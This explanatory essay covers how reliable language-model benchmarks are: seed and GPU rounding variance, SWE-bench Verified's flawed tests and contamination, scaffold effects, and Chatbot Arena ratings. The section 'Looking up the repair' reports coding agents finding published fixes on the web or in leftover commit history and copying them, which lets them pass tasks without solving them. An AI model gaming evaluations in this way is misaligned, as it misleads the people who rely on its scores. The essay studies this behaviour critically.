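"A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning" tested nine models with 20 random seeds, the numbers that start the software's sequence of random choices. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds, with the most variation on small benchmarks such as the 30-problem 2024 AIME. The 15-point figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because independent answers to 30 problems can't have a true standard deviation above 9.1 points, and the largest in the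 paper's main results for that exam is 8.9. The paper recommends at least ten runs on benchmarks of this size.

In the main comparison, the original model averaged 28.7% on the 2024 problems and 22.3% on the 2025 problems, over ten runs each. The table shows how much the retrained models improved on these scores. The standard errors in parentheses, calculated from the published standard deviations, account for variation in the sampled answers but not in the choice of problems.

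| Retrained model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 0.2 (2.4) | −1.0 (2.1) |
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 (2.9) | 0.4 (2.4) |
| II-Thought | 3.3 (2.4) | 1.7 (2.1) |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 (2.3) | 1.7 (2.6) |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 (2.0) | 4.7 (2.0) |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 (2.6) | 8.0 (2.1) |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but almost none of that improvement remained when Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models. They conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly. They read the smaller gains on the 2025 problems as a sign that the other methods were overfitted, meaning tuned to familiar tests.

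Chance can produce the same pattern. If a developer runs an unchanged model ten times and its scores have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the best run will beat the average by about 7 points. A developer who tries several versions and publishes the one with the best 2024 score will tend to pick a lucky one, and the luck won't carry over to new problems.

The retest may also underrate some models. An average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run, but a chart in the paper compares the retrained models' average scores with the spread of single runs of the original. All the improvements fall inside that spread, yet STILL-3's gain on the 2024 problems is 2.6 standard errors, so chance in sampling the answers is unlikely to explain it alone. FastCuRL is also hard to separate from DeepScaleR. They differ by 3.3 points on the 2025 problems, or 1.8 standard errors, and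 FastCuRL did slightly better on three of the other four benchmarks in the comparison.

Some gains were far too large to be due to chance. OpenThinker, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on reasoning written by a larger model, scored 30.5% on the 2024 problems and 26.0% on the 2025 ones, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the version it was trained from. Reinforcement learning also clearly helped some base models. One method, Oat-Zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 64.3% to 79.4% on the 500 problems of MATH-500, although Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%.

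Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computer clusters with different hardware. Average scores on the 2024 AIME differed between clusters by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Each average came from ten runs, and chance alone would typically spread five such averages over 4 or 5 points, so hardware may explain only part of the difference.

### Why greedy decoding doesn't settle it

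Greedy decoding should give the same text every time, but it often doesn't because of rounding. GPUs, the processors that run most language models, keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

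The order of the additions can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Servers save time by processing requests in batches, and the software divides the work according to the batch's size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the GPU adds four numbers for each request. With one request, the software splits the sum between two units of the chip, which compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$. With four requests, each unit handles whole requests and computes $((a+b)+c)+d$ for each.

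Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that the variation comes mainly from changes in batch size, rather than from parallel calculations finishing in an unpredictable order, which had been a common explanation. The company notes that a GPU does much of a matrix multiplication in parallel, yet gives exactly the same result every time it repeats one on the same data. The result changes when the batch size does, and batch size depends on how busy the server is, which customers can't see or control.

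Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

A rounding error can change the chosen token only if the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a reasoning model. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Near-ties are common in reasoning, and one changed token can redirect the rest of a long answer, as it can with compressed models.

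Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by running four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, which covered every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four), and three batch sizes. They repeated this in three number formats. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits per number, but BF16 keeps fewer significant digits. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps about seven. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy on the 2024 AIME across the 12 setups, in percentage points.

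| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The first two, both reasoning models, varied most. For the Qwen reasoning model in BF16, answers to the same AIME problem first diverged after 46 tokens on average, and their lengths had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. On the larger MATH-500, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, because changes on many problems largely cancel out.

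Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the same Qwen model's scores on the same AIME problems had a standard deviation of 6.3 points under random sampling. A single greedy run in BF16 was therefore no more repeatable across machines than a single sampled run. The greedy score varied with the hardware and the batch instead of the random seed.

Averaging over more answers reduces the variation from rounding along with other random variation. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers per AIME problem in BF16, the Qwen model's average score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six setups. With 64 answers, this fell to 0.4. Ordinary sampling would produce at least this much variation, so the AIME figures provide little evidence for their view that rounding adds error to sampled evaluations. The evidence is better on MATH-500, where switching this model from BF16 to FP32 lowered the standard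 deviation from 0.32 to 0.10 points.

### The price of identical output

People who run a model themselves can make its output repeatable, but the model then runs slower or uses more memory. The simplest fix is to run it in FP32. Yuan and colleagues report that this roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, and it makes differences in output rare but not impossible. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It is nearly as repeatable as full FP32 and uses 34% less memory.

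Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the GPU routines so that they add numbers in the same order at every batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 texts took 42 seconds with the new routines and 26 with the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted this approach. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives the slowdown in SGLang as about 34%.

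The slowdown can be larger on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output forces the whole batch onto the slower routines and cuts the tokens produced per second by 56%. Its alternative generates all text at full speed, then checks only the requests that need repeatable output and redoes any part that fails.

Zhao and colleagues keep the fast routines and hold the batch size constant instead. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt alone, then adds dummy requests to keep every batch the same size during text generation. In one test, generating a token for each of 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with the standard software, 88.4 with routines whose results don't depend on batch size, and 32.6 with CoRun. CoRun guarantees identical text only on the same hardware, software and number of GPUs, so a laboratory with different machines may still get different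 text.

Identical output helps engineers find bugs and lets other researchers check a result, but it doesn't make a score more accurate. If the model in the AIME example happened to solve six of its nine uncertain problems in a repeatable setup, it would score 70% every time, although its expected score is 65%. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend averaging many sampled runs where the budget allows, and using FP32 where it covers only one greedy run. Averaging also works for customers who use a model through a provider and can't choose its number format or batch size.

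## What passing the tests shows: SWE-bench Verified

Repeated runs make a score more precise, but they can't correct a bad scoring rule. Software tests can still be a bad scoring rule, even though a program either passes or fails them and nobody has to judge the wording of an answer. SWE-bench Verified uses such tests to score models on 500 repairs to real programs. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and announcements of new models came to include scores on it as standard. Eighteen months after the release, OpenAI stopped reporting those scores and advised other developers to stop too.

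### How SWE-bench scores a repair

The original SWE-bench (2023) draws on 12 open-source Python projects. When users find a bug, they describe it in a public post called an issue. Someone then writes a change to the code, called a patch, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. The patch usually comes with new tests, which are short programs that check whether the code now behaves as it should.

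For each task, the model gets the text of an issue and the code from before the repair, and it edits the files. The harness then runs two groups of tests that the model can't see, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass with the human patch, so they check whether the bug is gone. Tests in the second group pass with or without the patch, so they check whether the repair broke anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

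In principle, this avoids the Key Problem, since two patches with no lines in common can both pass. But programmers wrote the tests to check one particular patch, so a different correct patch may fail. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user notices that a function ignores its "copy" setting and asks whether they are missing something. To pass, the model must make the function warn that the setting is out of date, using the exact wording that the maintainers chose in a discussion the model can't read.

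OpenAI therefore had 93 Python developers check 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3, or reported another serious problem. At least one developer found the issue too vague in 38.3% of tasks and the tests unfair in 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and built SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

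One bad rating was enough to remove a task, so these percentages probably overstate how many tasks were faulty. If each of the three developers wrongly flagged a tenth of the good tasks, independently of the others, together they would remove 27% of them. OpenAI accepted such losses to be more confident in the tasks it kept.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new tasks were easier, with only 9% expected to take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with 22% of the original tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the original benchmark underrated models because it included impossible tasks.

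### Why OpenAI gave it up

The best scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% in one year, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Progress then slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months and examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

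The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details of the code that the issue doesn't mention | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% |
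| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| No serious fault | 40.6% |

A task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, has the first fault. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests start. The second fault occurs in a task from sympy, an algebra library. The human patch fixed three bugs in one function and its tests check all three fixes, but the issue describes only one.

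The percentages imply 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 83.6%, so a score of 80.9% left little room for measurable improvement. OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model often failed, which was a good way to find tests that reject correct patches but a poor way to find tests that accept wrong ones. When a test accepts a wrong patch, the model appears to have solved the task.

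The other reason for dropping the benchmark was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that isn't specified in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes the parameter and a guess at which later version of Django introduced it, so the model was using information about the finished software.

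To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 was given the human patch and had 15 turns to draw details out of each model. A judge model rated how much new information each model revealed, and in the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models could recall some of the material. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced details of the issue and the patch, including the line numbers of the change. OpenAI also says models do better on tasks they saw in training. But it gives examples of recall and no rate, so it's unclear how many points contamination added to any model's score.

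Someone with the weights could compute the probability a model assigns to the human-written patch instead of prompting the model to reproduce it, but that would not settle whether the model had memorized the patch either. GPT-5.2 reproduced a Django patch that makes a login function stop early if the username or password is missing, but a good programmer who read the issue might write the same two lines. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from another project's code word for word, which is better evidence of memorization because there are many ways to phrase a comment.

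### The same faults in its successor

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks from public and private projects. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

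An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Coding agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 of them broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the true share could be higher.

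Some faults were familiar, such as tests that require unstated details, while others let models pass too easily. The engineers identified weak tests, which an incomplete repair can pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The agent-based process gave a figure of 4.1%.

Broken tasks affect models' scores unevenly because models can pass some of them. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so if a model scores 80.3%, at least 7.7 points must come from broken tasks. The model may have benefited from weak tests, guessed what the hidden tests required, or remembered the solution. An agent with internet access could also have looked it up.

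### Looking up the repair

The public history of an open-source project contains the patch for every repaired bug. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often agents use these patches. Jain works at Cursor, which sells a coding model, Composer, that competes with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The post also promotes Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses private code.

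Jain had an auditing agent read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting. The agent was not shown which attempts had passed. In 57% of the attempts, Opus found the merged patch or the repaired file on the web and copied it almost exactly. In 9%, it found the later repair in the project's version history, which the test setup had left on the machine. Opus had retrieved the solution in 63% of the attempts that passed.

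Cursor then reran the test without the version history and with internet access limited to downloading software packages. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, which makes it harder to dismiss the study as an attack on a competitor.

Those lookups account for about 55 of Opus's 87 points, so if it had been unable to solve any of these tasks by itself, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It fell by only 14 points, so most of the time Opus seems to have looked up repairs that it could have written. The restrictions also kept the agent from reading ordinary documentation online, which may explain part of the loss.

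On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers other programming languages, closing these routes changed both the ranking and the apparent rate of progress.

| Model and reasoning setting | Standard setup | Restricted setup | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
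| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus improved by 14.8 points from version 4.6 to 4.8 in the standard setup, but by only 6.0 points in the restricted setup. Composer led GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 in the standard setup but trailed both in the restricted one.

The size of these effects depends on the prompt. Agents looked for existing solutions more often when it told them to keep working without stopping. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the future commit history from their test environments, but this does not prevent agents from finding solutions on the web. A benchmark could reasonably allow looking things up, since programmers do it in their jobs, but its scores would not show how well a model repairs a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

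### Different scores on the same tasks

An agent's score varies from run to run, even on the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its commands. They tested each combination at a temperature of 0 and at the model's recommended temperature. They ran each of these 12 setups ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a setup's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

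| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Average score | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 21.4% to 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 19.8% to 25.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 28.8% to 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 18.2% to 21.4% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 | 61.8% to 65.0% |

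Developers often report one run and present a gain of two or three points as progress. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard error of 2.1 points, so a three-point gain could easily be due to chance. With ten runs of each agent, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and the same gain is convincing, at least for these 500 tasks.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. The agent then read different files, ran different commands and produced a different repair.

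Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting two more figures alongside the average. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If $c$ of $m$ attempts at a task were successful, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

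For a task that an agent solved in three of ten attempts, pass@2 is 53% and pass^2 is 7%. The benchmark's figures are averages over all tasks. In the R2E-Gym scaffold, DeepSWE-preview had an average score of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 0.5%. The agent was therefore fairly consistent on many tasks, either solving or failing them nearly every time, and erratic on the rest.

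Which figure matters depends on how the model is used. A programmer who can check several proposed repairs and keep the best one benefits from a high pass@k. Anthropic points out that a company whose agent deals with customers unsupervised needs a high pass^k.

The scaffold can change a score far more than chance does. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of tasks, with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. Unlike the harnesses that gave LLaMA-65B different scores on MMLU, these scaffolds changed what the model could do, because they determined which files it saw and whether it could retry after an error.

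The computer that runs the agent also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, such as training a model or building an operating system from its source code. Agents scored 6 percentage points higher with the most computing resources than with the least, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

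ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of the experiment, separates two effects of giving agents more resources. Increases up to three times the resources specified for a task mainly prevented crashes that had nothing to do with the agents' ability, and were therefore a source of measurement error. Beyond that, extra resources helped the agents solve tasks that they couldn't solve before. This is a real difference in performance, but it depends on the machine as much as on the model.

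Six points is a large difference on this benchmark. *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings* found that only five points separated the agents ranked fifth to thirteenth, and that the gap was small enough to be noise in 24 of 25 pairs of neighboring agents. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench addressed part of the problem by running every task with plenty of spare time, memory and processing power, then setting limits high enough not to affect the results. This makes scores easier to compare, although an agent may still do worse on a customer's smaller machine.

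### Would a maintainer merge it?

A company that uses a coding agent wants changes that its programmers can accept. Even with correct tests and identical machines, a change that passes may not be acceptable, because tests check only part of what programmers look for.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often maintainers would merge patches that pass the tests. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects. They reviewed 296 patches written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and weren't told whether a person or a model had written each one. After adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency, METR found that they would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

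To calculate the allowance, METR mixed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before in with the models' patches. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would therefore score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 points lower than test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

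Some rejections concerned style or a project's conventions. In others, the patch passed every test but broke other code or did not fix the bug. OpenAI's audit of failed tasks was unlikely to find cases like these.

METR assumed that maintainers would also reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, they reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a patch worth merging for only one. OpenAI found that many tests reject correct solutions, but it looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely. METR's check may also miss some correct solutions, because a maintainer may reject a patch that works. With only 27 issues, a Wilson interval for the share where the tests wrongly failed a patch runs from about 1% to 18%.

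The study does not show that the models cannot write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, on old issues whose solutions they might have recognized.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tried to build the maintainers' standards into the scoring. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet to get any credit. The rest add to the score according to their weights.

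Several of the methods address faults found in SWE-bench. If a solution gives a function an unexpected name, a language model adapts the tests to that name, which would have prevented the pylint failure. Tests that the agent writes must fail on the old code, so it can't get credit for tests that check nothing. Before a task is final, its author tries to write a wrong solution that meets the criteria and a correct one that doesn't. Lu and colleagues report a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

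One task asks for a new function that prints warnings, to be used throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line and printed the others directly. The result on the screen is the same, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line will go there. Under the criteria, this is a blocker, so a patch that works gets zero. A maintainer might ask for a small correction and then merge the patch, but the benchmark doesn't allow for that.

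Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks, more projects and 43% more blockers. The new criteria emphasize thoroughness, such as fixing a bug in every place it occurs when the prompt mentions only one. Scores fell, and the ranking changed below the top two models.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
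| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |

A score of 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the patches. A model that clears every blocker on 60% of tasks and earns three quarters of the available weight on those tasks would score 45%. The criteria also reflect the judgment of the people who wrote them, and METR's maintainers disagreed with almost a third of their projects' past decisions. A direct check would be to have other maintainers review patches without knowing their scores.

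Cognition keeps the FrontierCode tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't audit them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels that benchmark "Flawed", and its *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels FrontierCode "Not enough info".

### What benchmark papers leave out

SWE-bench Verified was checked more than most benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, reviewed 445 papers that introduced new benchmarks or substantially changed old ones. These came from 46,114 papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed to those that mentioned benchmarks and language models. The review excluded papers about matters such as speed, papers without test results, and benchmarks that needed audio or video. A language model did the first screening and 29 experts did the rest.

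The experts then examined four parts of each benchmark: the ability it was supposed to measure, the task, the scoring rule, and the claims its creators based on the scores. *Measuring what Matters* reports that 78.2% of the papers defined the ability, but 47.8% of those definitions described a contested concept, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. To score answers, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matches with a reference answer. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

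Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. About a third compared the benchmark with similar ones, and about a third compared it with human performance. These counts also depend on judgment, since two experts who coded the same 46 papers had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.52. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

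It ends with eight recommendations, which can be applied to SWE-bench Verified.

| Recommendation | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | OpenAI named the ability to solve real software issues, which is broader than passing tests |
| Measure only that ability | Some tasks also require guessing a hidden name |
| Choose representative tasks | All come from 12 Python projects, and few take over an hour |
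| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | OpenAI documented the original benchmark's faults |
| Prepare for contamination | OpenAI warned of it at launch but published the tasks |
| Use statistics to compare models | The launch results came from one run per scaffold |
| Analyze the errors | OpenAI's audit came 18 months after the launch |
| Justify construct validity | METR compared test results with maintainers' decisions in 2026 |

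The third recommendation also applies to the AIME problems. Contestants can't use calculators, so the setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on these problems may therefore be a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers.

### Evidence that a score reflects an ability

Psychologists assess construct validity by checking whether tests of the same ability agree. Kearns's Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies this idea to language models.

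Large models do better than small ones at almost everything, so their scores on different tests rise together. In a group of children aged five to fifteen, reading and arithmetic scores would also rise together because both improve with age, and a statistician who ignored age might mistake this pattern for a general talent. When researchers apply factor analysis, the psychologists' standard method, to language models, the main "ability" they find largely reflects the number of weights.

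Computer scientists have a different method, which predicts scores from a model's size or from its results on other benchmarks. This method takes account of size but not of measurement error, so it treats faulty questions and lucky runs as if they were part of the model's ability. Kearns combined the two in what the thesis calls the structured capabilities model. In outline:

$$\text{ability} = g(\text{size}) + u \qquad\qquad \text{score} = f(\text{ability}) + e$$

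Here $g$ is the effect of size, $u$ is the part of a model's ability that size doesn't explain, $f$ relates ability to the score on a particular test, and $e$ is measurement error. Kearns fitted this equation to results from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. It removed the dominant factor that had stood for size and, allowing for the models' complexity, fitted the data better than factor analysis did. It also predicted scores on tests left out of the fitting better than the computer scientists' method did.

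The approach can reveal that a benchmark has little in common with others that are supposed to measure the same ability, but it can't detect a fault that they all share. If training data included the solutions to several coding benchmarks, a model could do well on all of them, and the scores would agree because the models had memorized the answers, not because they could code well. Evidence from outside the tests is therefore still necessary.

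For a coding benchmark, some of that evidence would come from checking the scoring rule. Engineers could write several correct repairs and some plausible wrong ones for each task, then count how often the tests misjudge them. The benchmark's creators would also have to show that scores hold up on bugs repaired after the models' training ended, in a setting where the models can't look up the published fixes. Access to the weights would help here by ensuring that the model hasn't changed since the new bugs appeared.

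If the score is meant to measure programming skill, it should correlate more strongly with scores on other coding tests than with scores on, say, history tests, after controlling for model size. It should also predict an outcome that people care about and that wasn't used to build the benchmark, such as the share of patches that maintainers merge or the time that programmers save. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified.

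## Letting people vote: Chatbot Arena and model judges

Much of what people ask chatbots for, such as a wedding speech, can't be checked by running tests, so evaluators have to ask people which answer they prefer. Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, does this on a large scale. A visitor types any request, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one, for "tie" or for "both are bad". The visitor learns which models wrote the answers only after voting.

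*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site collects comparisons instead of marks because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to apply the same marking scale, while each of them can say which of two answers is better. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes. Visitors bring their own questions, so developers have no fixed test to train on. Visitors judge only the text, so access to a model's weights makes no difference to the vote.

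### From votes to ratings

A simple table of win rates would favor models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model one rating, $R$, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Software then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The number 400 is a chess convention that makes a 400-point lead mean odds of ten to one. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes. The last column below shows how many head-to-head votes are needed for a lead of that size to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for telling it from a tie.

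| Lead in points | Share of votes won | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,200 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 |

Even with 1,200 votes, a true 20-point lead would miss the threshold about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 2,400 votes.

First place can therefore depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, moved one version of GPT-4 ahead of another to the top of the list. In both votes, the version that gained had lost to a much weaker model. If a model is expected to win 95% of its battles against an opponent, one loss lowers its rating about 19 times as much as one win raises it. The two versions were practically tied, which their ranks alone don't show.

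A single rating also hides differences between topics. Chiang and colleagues had a judge model compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53.3% on movie recommendations. Those win rates correspond to leads of about 590 and 20 points on Arena's scale. The overall rating therefore depends on which topics visitors ask about.

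### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. The launch announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), gave a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That rating put it in second place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). But Meta had published the weights of a different version, and testers reported that Maverick performed differently on other platforms.

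On April 8, the site's operators released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They said Meta's reading of their policy was not what they expected from developers, and that they were changing the policy. They also added the published version to the site, where it ranked 32nd by April 12.

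The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the list had nearly the same rating. The published Maverick also wasn't necessarily a poor model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of the 101 models in its benchmark index at the time of release, although the two lists don't cover the same models.

Published weights helped settle what had happened, because the operators could test the version everyone else was using. They still needed new votes to find out how people would rate it. Arena's policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a developer that wants a public score shortly before a release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard.

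### Why the best of many variants gets too high a rating

Developers could also test several variants privately and publish the score of only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million battles and counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release and ten from Google in the first three months of 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

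Picking the highest-scoring variant inflates the rating even if all the variants are equally good, just as the best of several AIME runs overstates a model's average. In a close match, one rating point corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points of the vote. With 1,000 votes, the standard error of a vote share is 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 rating points. The highest rating among ten equally good variants is on average 1.54 standard errors, or 17 points, too high.

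| Identical variants tested | Average inflation with 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

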